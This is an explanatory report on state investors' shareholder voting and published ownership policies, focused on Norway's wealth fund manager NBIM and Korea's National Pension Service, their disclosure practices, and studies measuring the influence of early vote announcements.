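# Published voting records and ownership policies as accountability for state investors

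## What can a state investor decide, and what can it publish?

A state investor is a public body that holds company shares for a state, usually a sovereign wealth fund, public pension fund or ministry. State investors have broadly the same rights as other shareholders, and they use them to press companies over executive pay, climate risk, the make-up of the board and other matters of public concern. A government that wanted the same changes by law would normally have to announce its plan, hear objections and give written reasons, but a shareholder has no such duties. Some states have tried to reduce this difference by publishing more about what they do as owners. Norway, for instance, puts its wealth fund's votes online, and until late 2025 it also announced decisions barring the fund from investing in named companies. The usefulness of such publication depends partly on how much of a company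 the state owns.

### Three kinds of owner

The Government Pension Fund Global (the Norwegian fund) invests Norway's petroleum revenue abroad. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), an arm of Norway's central bank, manages the fund and casts its votes. The fund holds shares in about 7,100 companies and on average owns 1.5% of every listed company in the world, according to NBIM's *Press conference 12 August* (2026). Its stakes can be worth a lot of money but carry only a small share of the votes. For example, its holding in the chip designer Nvidia was worth US$62 billion at the end of June 2026 but amounted to 1.28% of the company, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026).

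A domestic public pension fund usually owns larger stakes in fewer companies. In April 2026, South Korea's National Pension Service held over 5% in 267 listed Korean companies, with an average stake of 7.5%, and over 10% in 39 of them. Asia Business Daily's *If You Had Followed Just a Year Ago, You'd Be Rich* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm Leaders Index. The pension service owned 7.8% of Samsung Electronics and was the largest single shareholder in six companies, including the steelmaker POSCO and the internet company Naver. It cannot win a vote alone with stakes of that size, but a board takes a real risk by ignoring it.

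A ministry can own enough of a company to decide shareholder votes alone. Norwegian ministries directly manage the state's shares in 69 companies, including 67% of the energy company Equinor and 34% of the bank DNB, according to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *What the State owns* (2026). Equinor has one class of shares and its next-largest shareholder holds 3.2%, according to the company's *Our shareholders* (2026), so the ministry can outvote all the others combined. (Under dual-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others, a large stake may give much less control.) Norwegian company law requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, so the state's stakes are large enough to change Equinor's articles alone and to block any change to DNB's.

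The size of a government's stake can also be a misleading measure of its control, because a government can sign away its rights or acquire them without buying shares. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat or information rights, and said the government would vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions (OPB, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*, 2025). At U.S. Steel, the same government holds a "golden share" that carries no equity but gives it substantial control over specific company decisions, according to PBS's *What economic and policy experts think about the U.S. government's stake*.

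### What a shareholder can do

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, sets out shareholders' usual rights in the corporate governance principles it revised in 2023. Shareholders elect and remove directors, approve very large transactions and changes to the company's articles, and in many countries vote on executive pay. The board and the managers it appoints are responsible for strategy and operations.

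At a shareholder meeting, investors vote on management proposals, which come from the board and cover matters such as electing directors, approving pay plans and appointing the auditor. They also vote on shareholder proposals, which come from investors and might request a report on climate risk, but these are rare. *Leading by Example* (Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich, 2026) studied 190,169 proposals on which NBIM, where Wegerich works, had voted between 2019 and 2022. Only 1.3% came from shareholders, and about half of all the proposals were to elect a director. An investor with a specific concern, such as how a company tests its products, will therefore seldom find it on the ballot. The investor can file a proposal itself if it meets the local threshold, or vote against the directors it holds responsible. If it votes against directors without giving its reason, the company may not know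 what the concern is.

State investors exert much of their influence through engagement, the private dialogue in which an investor tries to change a company's conduct. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) held 2,058 meetings with companies in the first half of 2026 and raised topics such as governance and sustainability at 43% of them, according to NBIM's *The investments* (2026). South Korea's National Pension Service selects companies for private talks if they lack a reasonable dividend policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Pension Service to Expand Disclosure of Voting Direction* (2026). The OECD encourages such dialogue as long as companies do not give one investor information they keep from the market.

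An investor can also sell its shares, which is fairly easy when it holds 1.5% of a company. The Norwegian fund has sold both through exclusion, a formal ethical procedure with a published outcome, and through risk-based divestment, where the manager sells on financial grounds. A ministry has less freedom to sell. Norway's parliament, the Storting, decided in 2001 that the state should keep at least two thirds of what is now Equinor. Selling also ends the investor's say in the company, so an investor cannot threaten to sell very often.

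### How a vote reaches the meeting

Large investors rarely attend meetings. They vote by proxy, which means that somebody else casts the vote on their instructions. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Shareholder Voting Process* (2020) sets out the usual sequence, drawing on a review of 66 national markets:

1. The company sets the agenda, typically 30 to 60 days before the meeting, and sends out the papers. A custodian, the institution that holds the shares for the investor, confirms how many shares the investor can vote, usually as of a fixed "record date".
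2. A proxy adviser, a firm that sells voting research, recommends how to vote on each item. NBIM's adviser also applies NBIM's own guidelines, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues explain, and on most management proposals no NBIM employee reviews the result.
3. The investor sends its instruction, generally through an online platform, and can still change it.
4. The cut-off date arrives, after which the instruction is final. In 89% of the countries reviewed this fell three days or more before the meeting. The date varies even between companies in the same country, because registrars, custodians and platforms each add their own processing time.
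5. At the meeting a representative or an electronic system casts the vote, and the service provider reports back that it has carried out the instruction.

A published vote records only the instruction the investor gave. NBIM's review found no market in which companies routinely confirmed to shareholders that they had counted the votes. The instruction may also cover fewer shares than the investor owns. NBIM cannot vote shares it has lent out, and it does not consistently recall them before meetings. On 30 June 2026, about 8% of the fund's equities by value were on loan, based on the balance sheet in its half-year report.

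The cut-off date also matters because other investors can follow an investor's lead only if it announces its vote before then.

### Why a vote needs no hearing

A government that wanted to stop the same person from being both chair of a company's board and its chief executive would normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and explain its final decision. Similarly, the OECD recommends that governments consult companies, shareholders and other stakeholders on new rules, and that regulators' rulings be "timely, transparent and fully explained". It asks much less of institutional investors. They should disclose their voting policies, but disclosing the actual votes is only "good practice", and disclosure to the investor's own clients can be enough. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) uses its votes to oppose combining the two roles, and companies have no right to comment first. *Voting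 is one of our most important means of influence* lists the election of a combined chair and chief executive among the key areas in which NBIM votes against proposals.

A decent reason for the difference is that a regulation binds every company it covers, while a vote is the use of a property right, and an investor with 1.5% of the votes can't bind anyone. That reason weakens as the stake grows, and at Equinor the ministry's vote alone decides any ordinary resolution. It weakens further when the owner also regulates the company. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article on the Intel deal, points out that the US government can now make rules that affect Intel, or decline to enforce them, while holding its shares. Congress had no part in the deal, and the article finds nothing in the deal's terms to protect against this conflict of interest.

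### What counts as accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than openness or good behaviour, which people often mean by the word, and one can check it against a real case. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. It need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

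Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, formal or informal, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. A state investor that publishes its votes and answers its critics is therefore accountable on the first view, but on Bovens's view it is accountable only if somebody can sanction it for a bad answer.

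Transparency falls short for a related reason. It gives a forum the facts it needs but does not oblige anyone in particular to examine them. The Norwegian fund does have forums: NBIM answers to the executive board of Norges Bank, the bank manages the fund under a mandate from the Ministry of Finance, and the ministry answers to the Storting. But these forums are all Norwegian, and the fund invests only abroad. People who live beside a mine in which the fund holds shares can look up how it voted, but they are not part of that chain and cannot summon anyone to explain.

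A decision is legitimate if it was rightfully made, and legitimacy and accountability can each exist without the other. A ministry might fully explain a vote, and be punished for it by parliament, when it never had the authority to use its shares for that purpose. Bovens grants that consultation may add to a decision's legitimacy, but does not count it as accountability, because people give their views before the decision and the accounting comes afterwards. Public acceptance, which researchers measure in experiments, is distinct from both, and people can accept a decision that nobody had the right to make.

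### A policy, a record and a reasoned decision

State investors publish three main kinds of document about their conduct as owners.

A policy published beforehand gives a forum a standard to judge by. Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM's) *Global voting guidelines*, for example, commit it to supporting boards by default and describe when it will not. The Norwegian government's white paper on ownership gives the state's rationale and goal for each company it owns directly. Published policies also help companies predict votes. But a policy cannot account for a particular act, because it is written before the act happens. Its wording may also be broad. NBIM withholds support when it considers a board unable "to operate effectively", a phrase that could justify many different votes.

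A voting record shows a forum what the investor did, and the forum can hardly ask useful questions without knowing that. But a list of votes for and against contains no justification. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting records*, its published voting instructions go back to 2013, but its explanations start only in April 2020 and cover only votes against the board's recommendation. A list of votes also leaves out private meetings and sales, through which some owners exert most of their influence. If an owner has promised to vote with the board, as the US government has at Intel, a complete voting record would reveal almost nothing.

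A reasoned decision on a single company offers the fullest explanation. It names the company, sets out the facts and gives reasons why they do or do not breach a stated norm. Norway's exclusion decisions are based on documents of this kind. South Korea is moving a little in the same direction. Its health ministry announced in February 2026 that the pension fund would publish detailed reasons whenever its stewardship committee decides on an opposing vote, Asia Business Daily reported. Such a document contains a judgment on the company, but in Bovens's scheme it counts as the state investor's explanation of its own conduct, which somebody else still has to question.

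The power to question an investor and penalize it for a poor answer has to come from outside the documents it publishes. The Storting can change the law that governs the Norwegian fund, and the Ministry of Finance can rewrite the fund's mandate. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires an obligation to explain. He allows that an actor may impose this obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but an investor that publishes only by choice can stop when the questions become awkward.

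## How does Norway's fund publish its votes?

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has expanded the Norwegian fund's voting record in stages. Until 2021, it normally published a vote only after the meeting, too late for anyone to respond. That year, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues describe, it began publishing its voting intentions five days before each meeting for every company in the portfolio, along with its reasons for opposing a board. NBIM chose five days because its staff need until then to finish their research and agree on a vote. In 2024, it added longer explanations for selected votes, according to NBIM's *Our voting First half 2025* (2025).

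The press can therefore report NBIM's position while a vote is still open. On the Saturday before BP's annual meeting of 23 April 2026, NBIM announced that it would support the election of BP's chair, Albert Manifold, and oppose a climate group's request for more detail on the company's spending plans, according to Newswav's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund supports BP chair's election*. At some companies, other investors can still change their votes after NBIM announces its own, so researchers have been able to measure whether they follow NBIM.

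### From guideline to vote

NBIM has published its views on corporate governance since 2007. Each position paper covers one topic, such as whether the same person should be both chair and chief executive. Its "expectations" cover sustainability topics such as climate change and human rights. The global voting guidelines turn these views into voting rules.

The guidelines often require less than the positions they are based on. For example, NBIM wants each gender to make up at least 30% of a board, and 61% of the boards in its portfolio fell short of that in the first half of 2025. But in most developed markets, it generally votes against a board over gender balance only if the board has fewer than two women or fewer than two men, and 91% of companies there met that standard. NBIM takes the same approach to executive pay. It would like chief executives to be paid mostly in salary and shares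 that they must hold for years, but few companies do this, and NBIM considers it unconstructive to oppose most of the world's pay packages. So a vote for a board doesn't mean that NBIM is satisfied with it. NBIM plans to raise some of these thresholds over time.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues call a vote automatic if NBIM's proxy adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services, casts it without review by NBIM's voting team, and manual if a team member reviews the proposal and votes. In their data, the share of votes on management proposals that were automatic ranged from 66% on pay to 90% on mergers and reorganisations. NBIM's staff reviewed shareholder proposals much more often, including 93% of those on human rights and social matters. The researchers got this information from NBIM's internal database. The public record does not distinguish automatic from manual votes, so a reader can't tell whether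 anybody at NBIM considered a particular proposal.

The people who pick the fund's investments also help decide how it votes at companies where NBIM has a large active holding. In the first half of 2025, they took part in voting decisions at 533 companies, which made up 55% of the value of the fund's shares.

NBIM publishes a short decision tree for voting on shareholder proposals. It votes against a proposal if the topic is not material (important enough to affect the company's value), or if the proposal makes unreasonable demands or tries to set the company's strategy. It supports the remaining proposals only where the company's disclosure, performance or management looks inadequate. In Japan and Australia, shareholders can submit only binding proposals, typically changes to a company's governing documents, so NBIM may reject a reasonable request because it does not belong in those documents.

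NBIM can also vote against directors when it thinks they have neglected a sustainability risk, but it tries private talks first. It identified 182 companies with heightened risks in the first half of 2025 and voted against directors at 24 of them, 21 over climate change and three over social risks.

These rules make the votes of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) fairly predictable, with one legal exception. NBIM says it will not apply its policies where US regulators would treat doing so as an attempt to influence control of a US-listed company.

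### The votes of 2025

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 meetings in 2025, according to its report *Government Pension Fund Global Responsible investment 2025*. Boards put forward 105,985 of the proposals, and NBIM supported 94% of those. It agreed with the board on every item at 70% of the meetings.

The 94% includes many routine votes on accounts and auditors, so it is not very informative by itself. The subjects on which NBIM opposed boards are more revealing. It voted against 315 executive pay packages worldwide, and at 339 US companies it opposed the election of a chair who was also chief executive. At 116 Japanese companies it voted against directors because it considered the company's cross-shareholdings (stakes that companies hold in one another) excessive. The Japanese votes followed from a new guideline, and votes against boards jumped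 when NBIM introduced it.

NBIM supported 73 sustainability proposals from shareholders in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE (2026), a publication for pension investors. The number of these proposals on the ballot fell from 472 to 316, and the share NBIM supported fell from 34% to 23%. At its 2024 rate, NBIM would have supported about 107 proposals in 2025, so the shorter ballot accounts for roughly 53 of the 87-proposal drop and the lower support rate accounts for the other 34.

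Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) attributes that reluctance to "a decline in the quality of the underlying proposals", many of which it considered misdirected or immaterial. Some evidence supports this. Five proponents filed more than a third of the sustainability proposals in the first half of 2025, and some companies faced pairs of proposals, one to scrap a policy and another to strengthen it. An investor that likes the policy will vote against the proposal to scrap it, so if NBIM counts both as sustainability proposals, its support rate could fall without any change in its views. But the totals would look the same if NBIM had become stricter, and someone would have to read the proposals to tell which explanation is right.

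NBIM's support also varied a lot by subject. In the first half of 2025, it backed more than 80% of proposals on companies' lobbying and political spending, but only 20% of those on climate, down from 28% a year earlier. In September 2026, it still backed a climate proposal asking Nike to disclose how it would reach its emissions targets, which shareholders rejected (Kaye, 2026, *Nike shareholders reject climate proposal backed by Norway wealth fund*).

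### One meeting, line by line

Anyone can look up a company on NBIM's website and see how it voted at each meeting. The page for the oil company Exxon Mobil's annual meeting of 29 May 2024, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024), has 18 lines:

| Proposal | Board's recommendation | NBIM's vote | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.5 and 1.7–1.11: elect ten directors | For | For | None |
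| 1.6: elect Joseph Hooley | For | Against | Specific to Exxon |
| 1.12: elect Darren Woods | For | Against | Standard text |
| 2: ratify the auditor | For | For | None |
| 3: approve executive pay (advisory) | For | For | None |
| 4: revisit pay incentives for cutting emissions | Against | Against | Standard text |
| 5: report on gender and racial pay gaps | Against | For | Standard text |
| 6: report on the financial effect of lower plastics demand | Against | Against | Same text as item 4 |
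| 7: report on the social impact of plant closures or the energy transition | Against | Against | Same text as item 4 |

NBIM opposed the board on three items and gave reasons on six. Only the explanation for Hooley was written specifically for Exxon. The company had sued shareholders over a proposal they had submitted, and NBIM held Hooley responsible as lead independent director and chair of the nominating and governance committee. It credited him with the value Exxon had generated during his tenure, but worried that such lawsuits could harm shareholders' rights. The explanation tells citizens what Exxon did, why NBIM objected and why it held this director responsible, which gives those who disagree enough information to challenge NBIM's decision.

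The fund's reason for opposing Woods is a general statement that one person should not be both chair and chief executive. It includes an exception for company founders, which can hardly apply at a company as old as Exxon. The standard text still works well enough here because the rule is simple and anyone can check that Woods held both jobs.

It works much less well for the shareholder proposals. NBIM gave the same explanation, word for word, for rejecting items 4, 6 and 7, which was that Exxon had no significant gaps in how it managed or reported "the relevant sustainability risk". The three proposals concern different risks, but NBIM didn't name any of them or mention any evidence in its explanation, so a reader who thinks Exxon's reporting on plastics is poor has nothing specific to dispute.

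Item 5 is odder, because NBIM supported it against the board's advice without explaining why Exxon should report on pay gaps. The text describes good sustainability reporting in general and lists grounds for both supporting and rejecting proposals. NBIM's page *Vår stemmegivning* shows that it used the same paragraph two years later for a human-rights vote at the software company Palantir. Follow This, a group that campaigns on climate at oil companies' meetings, also quoted the paragraph, and its *Norway Voting Report* (2024) called the situation "confusing and unsatisfactory" for people who want to know how committed NBIM is to sustainability.

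Standard text causes the same problem on routine items. When Norges Bank Investment Management opposed one company's choice of auditor, it mentioned the auditor's independence, possible concerns about the accounts and excessive fees for other work, but did not say which of these applied. At another company's meeting in 2026, it used the same paragraph about fair nomination procedures to explain one vote against and two abstentions, so readers cannot tell why it treated the items differently.

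The Exxon page also omits the number of shares NBIM voted and the result of each vote, so a citizen has to find out elsewhere whether Hooley kept his seat.

The reasons on these pages go further than NBIM's official policy, which commits it to explaining only votes against the board. But Norges Bank Investment Management's *Exxon Mobil Corporation* records an earlier Exxon meeting at which NBIM sided with the board against a report on potential oil spills off Guyana and gave no reason. NBIM also gave no reason for its vote on an earlier climate proposal at Shell. When the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer asked about that vote, NBIM declined to add anything to its published record.

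In May 2024, when shareholders asked Shell to align its medium-term emissions targets with the Paris climate agreement, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) again supported the board. This time it gave a reason specific to the company, which someone who follows the oil industry could agree or disagree with. In *Shell Plc* (2024), NBIM said it believed that Shell's strategy had changed under a new chief executive but kept the core parts of a plan compatible with the agreement. It had also encouraged Shell to disclose more about its direction in the mid-2030s.

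### An outside audit

Framtiden i våre hender (Future in Our Hands), a Norwegian environmental group, regularly compares these votes with NBIM's climate commitments. NBIM wants the companies it invests in to reach net zero emissions by 2050. The group's report *The Oil Fund Fails to Meet Its Own Climate Goals* found that NBIM had supported seven of the 16 climate-related proposals it counted for 2023. *Oil Fund VoteWatch* (Brooks, 2024) makes the same comparison for 21 resolutions at 16 companies in the first half of 2024.

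The group's audit of 2025 covered 23 priority votes at 12 companies that were expanding oil and gas production, including BP, Shell and Chevron. Reuters (2026) reported that NBIM had signalled disapproval of management in only three cases, by voting against directors at Petrobras, ExxonMobil and Chevron. Lucy Brooks, the group's adviser on sustainable finance, warned that NBIM's retreat from active engagement could become permanent.

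In the reply that Reuters published, NBIM did not dispute the count. It said voting was "one of several tools" and that it talked directly and extensively with companies, including the largest emitters. It still expected them to align with net zero and to publish credible plans with dates.

The audit is better evidence of how NBIM votes than of how much it cares about climate risk. The group decided which votes were priorities, and a different list could give a different score. A vote against a director may also have nothing to do with climate. At Exxon in 2024, NBIM opposed one director over a lawsuit and another over his dual role, and a simple tally could count both as climate protests. Because the votes are public, anyone can redo the count with another list, but outsiders can't check the private conversations NBIM relies on in its defence.

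Brooks also criticised NBIM's votes at BP in April 2026. BP's board wanted to withdraw two older climate-reporting resolutions, saying that newer, more standardised reporting had superseded them, and NBIM had announced its support. According to Ferman (2026), in *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*, a majority of shareholders voted to keep the reporting obligations, and the chair received just under 82% of the vote, where directors usually get close to 100%. NBIM had rejected the climate group's separate proposal on spending plans as "overly prescriptive". It used the same wording at another oil company to turn down a request for a report on strategy under declining demand for oil and gas. After the criticism, NBIM told Reuters that strategy and spending were matters for boards and managers.

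In Bovens's terms, the group can question NBIM and judge its answers but has no formal power over it. It can embarrass NBIM in the press or persuade the Storting to ask the same questions.

### What the record leaves out

The largest omission is the content of private dialogue. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025, and climate change came up in 422 of the meetings. NBIM publishes such counts for 21 categories, from capital management to children's rights, but for most companies it does not reveal what it asked for or what answer it got. One exception is its talks with the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32, which share a bauxite mine in the Brazilian Amazon. NBIM named both companies and published three objectives for the talks, including better management of biodiversity. Its explanation of the Shell vote also disclosed one of its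 requests.

In early 2025, NBIM thought 182 companies had heightened sustainability risks. It chose not to vote against directors at some of them because private talks had led to progress, and at others because they met its expectations or had no suitable director up for election. Without the missing information, a reader of the voting record would see all of these as ordinary support for the board.

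NBIM has tried to show that its talks with companies make a difference. It compared 59 companies it had pressed to adopt net zero targets with similar companies it had not pressed. By 2025, 17% of the 59 had set science-based targets, compared with between 2% and 16% in the four comparison groups. This is mildly encouraging, but 17% is only ten companies, one comparison group did almost as well, and the companies may have differed in ways the matching missed. NBIM also selected the cases itself, and outsiders cannot check its account of the meetings against the notes.

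The record also omits the votes NBIM loses by lending shares. NBIM always keeps some shares in each company so that it can vote at every meeting, and it may lend fewer when it has a significant stake or before an important vote. Lending earned the fund about 5.8 billion kroner in 2025, so holding shares back costs it money. NBIM warns on each meeting page that the votes cast may differ significantly from the fund's holding, but the public cannot tell whether it gave up votes at an important meeting.

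NBIM also rarely publishes its reasons for supporting a board. In 2025 it cast about 100,000 votes in favour of management proposals. Explaining each one would waste time, since most are routine and the guidelines already make support the default. But a few are as controversial as anything NBIM opposes. At Shell's 2024 meeting, NBIM explained its vote against the shareholders' climate proposal but gave no reason for approving the company's own energy transition strategy. A reader can infer one from the explanation a line below, but only because shareholders had put a rival proposal on the ballot.

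## What changes when a large state investor announces its votes?

Since 2021, NBIM has announced its votes in advance, but its influence on other investors is hard to measure because they often object to the same things. If a board proposes an excessive pay package, NBIM and many other investors will probably oppose it, including some who haven't seen NBIM's announcement. Comparing NBIM's votes with everyone else's would therefore exaggerate its influence.

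### Meetings where it was too late to follow

Fahlenbrach and colleagues used the cut-off dates for proxy votes to test whether NBIM's announcements influence other investors. NBIM always announces its votes five calendar days before a meeting, but the deadline for voting instructions varies by company. If the deadline is three days before the meeting, other institutions have two days to change their votes. If it is six days before, the announcement comes too late to affect their votes. NBIM does the same research either way, so if opposition grows only where investors still had time to react, the announcement is the likely cause. The deadlines depend mostly on intermediaries' processing times, which the researchers argue are unrelated to NBIM or to how well a company is run.

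Their final sample contains 9,577 proposals at 1,780 companies in 49 countries, from 2019 to 2022. Of these, 7,139 are management proposals that NBIM opposed and 2,438 are shareholder proposals. The researchers subtracted NBIM's own votes, so the results show only what other shareholders did. Their simplest regression implies these average levels of opposition to the management proposals:

| Could other investors still react? | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | Change (points) |
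|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 13.35% | 15.37% | +2.02 |
| No | 11.55% | 10.38% | −1.17 |

The two changes differ by 3.19 percentage points. This "difference-in-differences" estimate uses the companies with early deadlines to represent what would have happened at the others without advance notice. The estimate falls to 2.8 points once the researchers allow for the type of proposal, the recommendations of the two main proxy advisers and lasting differences between companies.

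For comparison, opposition to a proposal is 12.0 points higher when Institutional Shareholder Services recommends voting against it and 6.5 points higher when its rival Glass Lewis does. These figures may overstate the advisers' influence, because advisers tend to object to proposals that shareholders would have disliked anyway.

Suppose shareholders cast 100 million votes on a director. NBIM holds one million of them, and another 12 million would go against the director whatever NBIM did. If NBIM announces its opposition too late to influence other shareholders, the total against is 13%. If it announces in time, the estimate implies another 2.8 million votes against, for a total of 15.8%. NBIM has then moved almost three other votes for each one it owns, but the director still wins easily.

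Few votes are close enough for a shift of this size to change the result. *The Value of Dissent* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 713 of about 181,500 usable proposals from 2021 to 2023, or 0.4%, passed or failed by five percentage points or less.

NBIM's announcements seem to have a larger effect on votes on shareholder proposals, but the evidence is weaker. When NBIM announced its support in time, other investors' support rose by 4.87 points, while its opposition had no clear effect. About 98% of the US proposals and 99% of the Japanese ones had late deadlines, so the test mostly compares those two countries with Italy and Poland. Shareholder proposals often cover different issues across these countries, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues advise caution.

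### When the reason matters

Other investors may be reacting to NBIM's reasons as well as to its votes. The researchers split the management proposals by type of reason and type of company:

| Management proposals that NBIM opposed | Rise in others' opposition (points) | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8 | Yes |
| Reason concerned the board | 4.3 | Yes |
| Reason concerned pay | 6.8 | Borderline |
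| Reason required judgment | 3.2 | Yes |
| Reason rested on a numerical threshold | 1.6 | No |
| Company smaller than its country's median | 4.3 | Yes |
| Final support between 30% and 70% | 6.2 | No |

This pattern is consistent with investors learning something from NBIM. A vote against a director who sits on more than five boards follows directly from the published guidelines, so the announcement adds little information. A judgment that a board has failed to oversee a serious risk is harder to predict. The effect also appears about 6.7 points larger when NBIM staff reviewed the proposal than when the vote was automatic, though that estimate is imprecise. Other investors can't see which votes staff reviewed, so they would have to guess from the explanation or the size of the company.

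These comparisons are only suggestive, because NBIM doesn't choose at random which proposals its staff review or which reasons it gives. Contentious proposals attract more attention from everyone. In 2022, the effect was also 4.8 to 6.4 points larger at meetings whose pages on NBIM's website had an above-average number of visits. Those visits may have come from investors looking for guidance or from people following an existing dispute.

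### How solid is the estimate?

Alexis Wegerich, one of the three authors, is NBIM's head of environmental, social and governance (ESG) analytics, and NBIM has an interest in showing that its announcements work. The study is also hard for outsiders to repeat because it relies on NBIM's internal voting database and on deadlines supplied by its proxy adviser.

The design has its own weaknesses. More than a third of the raw 3.19-point gap comes from opposition falling at the companies with early deadlines. The number of those companies in the data also dropped from 2,139 to 1,431 between the two periods, and the ones that left were smaller and less profitable. The researchers again got 2.8 points when they used only companies present in both periods, so the change in sample probably doesn't drive the result.

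A larger concern is that about a third of the sample comes from the United States, where nearly all meetings have late deadlines, so there is almost no comparison group. Without the United States, the estimate is 2.3 points, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Reweighting the data so that companies in the two groups are similar in size, profitability and NBIM ownership gives 2.2 points, also borderline. Because the data begin in 2019, only one comparison, 2019 with 2020, can test whether the two groups were moving in parallel before the change.

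The researchers also dropped companies whose deadlines moved from one side of NBIM's announcement to the other. They call such cases rare, but this step cut the number of proposals from 373,004 to 301,888.

In most versions of the analysis, the effect is between two and four points. The direction seems fairly secure, since it holds up in many different checks, but the second digit of "2.8" is not very reliable. The figure also applies only where investors have time to react, and NBIM announced its votes too late for that on about a quarter of the management proposals in the 2021–2022 data.

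### Do the directors leave?

A director who wins with 84% of the vote keeps the seat but may still choose to leave, or the board may not nominate them again. Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 41,760 director elections to see whether the extra opposition made directors more likely to leave.

Directors who attract opposition often work at companies with other troubles, which could push them out anyway. To account for this, the researchers used only the part of the opposition that arose because other investors had time to follow NBIM (an "instrumental variable" approach). They left out chief executives, whom a company is unlikely to remove from its board because of such a vote. Each additional percentage point of opposition raised the chance that a director left within two years by 2.1 percentage points. The researchers detected no effect within one year and found a less certain effect of 2.8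 points within three.

Only 2.1% of directors in the sample left within two years, so one more point of opposition roughly doubled a director's chance of leaving. NBIM's announcement added about 2.5 points of opposition in these elections. Taken literally, that would raise the chance from about 2% to about 7%.

The estimated effect seems too large for a few extra votes to produce. An earlier study of US elections, which Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite, found that a percentage point of opposition raised a director's chance of departure by only 2% to 3% of its starting level. Their explanations for the difference include their longer time horizon and their focus on directors about whom NBIM had persuaded other investors. But their estimate is imprecise, and it assumes that giving other investors time to follow NBIM affects a director's career only through the final vote count. The result is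 decent evidence that boards notice opposition, but much weaker evidence of how many directors have left because of NBIM.

### A before-and-after comparison in the United States

Mary Ellen Carter of Boston College and three other academics studied over 174,000 proposals at more than 2,200 US companies between 2013 and 2024, and summarise their results in *The Impact of Early Release of Voting Positions and Engagement* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Management proposals that NBIM opposed received significantly less support after 2021, when NBIM announced its votes early, than before. The effect was strongest in director elections. NBIM's early opposition also made proposals more likely to get less than 80% support, a level at which boards often feel they have to respond.

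This sample is much larger than the one Fahlenbrach and colleagues used, but the comparison is weaker. Almost all US deadlines are late, so there is no sizeable group of meetings where investors saw NBIM's position when they could no longer act on it. Anything else that changed around 2021 could therefore look like NBIM's influence. For example, NBIM might have started opposing more contentious directors, or other investors might have independently adopted similar policies. Carter and her co-authors separate NBIM's effect from that of the proxy advisers, which rules out one alternative explanation but leaves others.

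The details of the results make NBIM's influence more plausible. Carter and colleagues found a smaller effect when NBIM opposed a combined chair and chief executive, a vote anyone could have predicted from its policy, and a larger one when it objected to a director over pay or too many other commitments. The effect was also larger when the two main proxy advisers disagreed with each other. A general rise in discontent among US shareholders would not obviously produce this pattern.

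They also found that NBIM's position had more influence when NBIM had met the company before the vote. They suggest that other investors take such a meeting as a sign that NBIM is well informed. If so, part of the influence of NBIM's public votes comes from private conversations that other investors can't check.

### Korea's disclosure thresholds

Since 2019, a South Korean rule has required the National Pension Service to announce its votes before a company's shareholder meeting if it owns at least 10% of the company, or if the company makes up at least 1% of the fund's domestic share portfolio.

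Kim, Ra and colleagues (2021) used these thresholds in *Anchoring Effect of Pre-Meeting Vote Disclosures*. A company in which the pension service owns 9.9% should be much like one in which it owns 10.1%, but only the second is subject to the rule. The researchers used a "regression discontinuity" design, which compares companies just below a threshold with companies just above it and attributes a sudden jump in the outcome to the rule. They measured how often other institutional investors voted the same way as the pension service, and also compared voting before and after the rule took effect.

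The study found that early disclosure made other institutions more likely to vote with the pension service, mainly when the service opposed management. The effect was stronger among institutions likely to have conflicts of interest. This may be because a fund manager seeking a company's business finds it easier to oppose the company's board once the country's largest pension fund has publicly done so.

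This study can show which kinds of investors changed their behaviour, whereas Fahlenbrach and colleagues could see only the totals in their Norwegian study. Its main limitation is that the results apply only to companies near the thresholds, which may be few. Even in April 2026, the pension service owned more than 10% of only 39 companies. The results would also be misleading if the pension service adjusted its holdings to stay below a threshold, or if some other rule applied from the same level of ownership.

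The two investors also hold different stakes, with the Korean fund at 10% of a company and NBIM at 1.5%. Other shareholders may follow the Korean fund because its votes make a defeat for the board more likely, whereas NBIM mostly has to rely on the quality of its reasons. Despite the differences between the investors and between the study designs, both studies found that other shareholders follow.

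### What share prices add

If shareholders think that NBIM's opposition will improve a company, the company's share price should rise when NBIM announces that opposition. Chiu and colleagues tested this on 703 proposals that passed or failed by no more than five percentage points. NBIM had opposed the board's position on 230 of them. They measured each company's return over the three days around the announcement, minus the return of its local market.

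Shares beat the market by an average of 0.62% when NBIM opposed the board, and did not move clearly either way when it agreed. A regression that controls for company size and valuation gives 1.56%, but because of how the researchers set it up, that figure isn't an average for actual companies, so 0.62% is easier to interpret.

One of these cases was Wacker Neuson, a German maker of construction equipment. In May 2022, NBIM announced that it would oppose the company's request for authority to issue new shares without first offering them to existing shareholders. The proposal failed at the meeting five days later. The strongest reactions in the study were to proposals of this type, which risked diluting shareholders' stakes, with an average gain of 2.4%.

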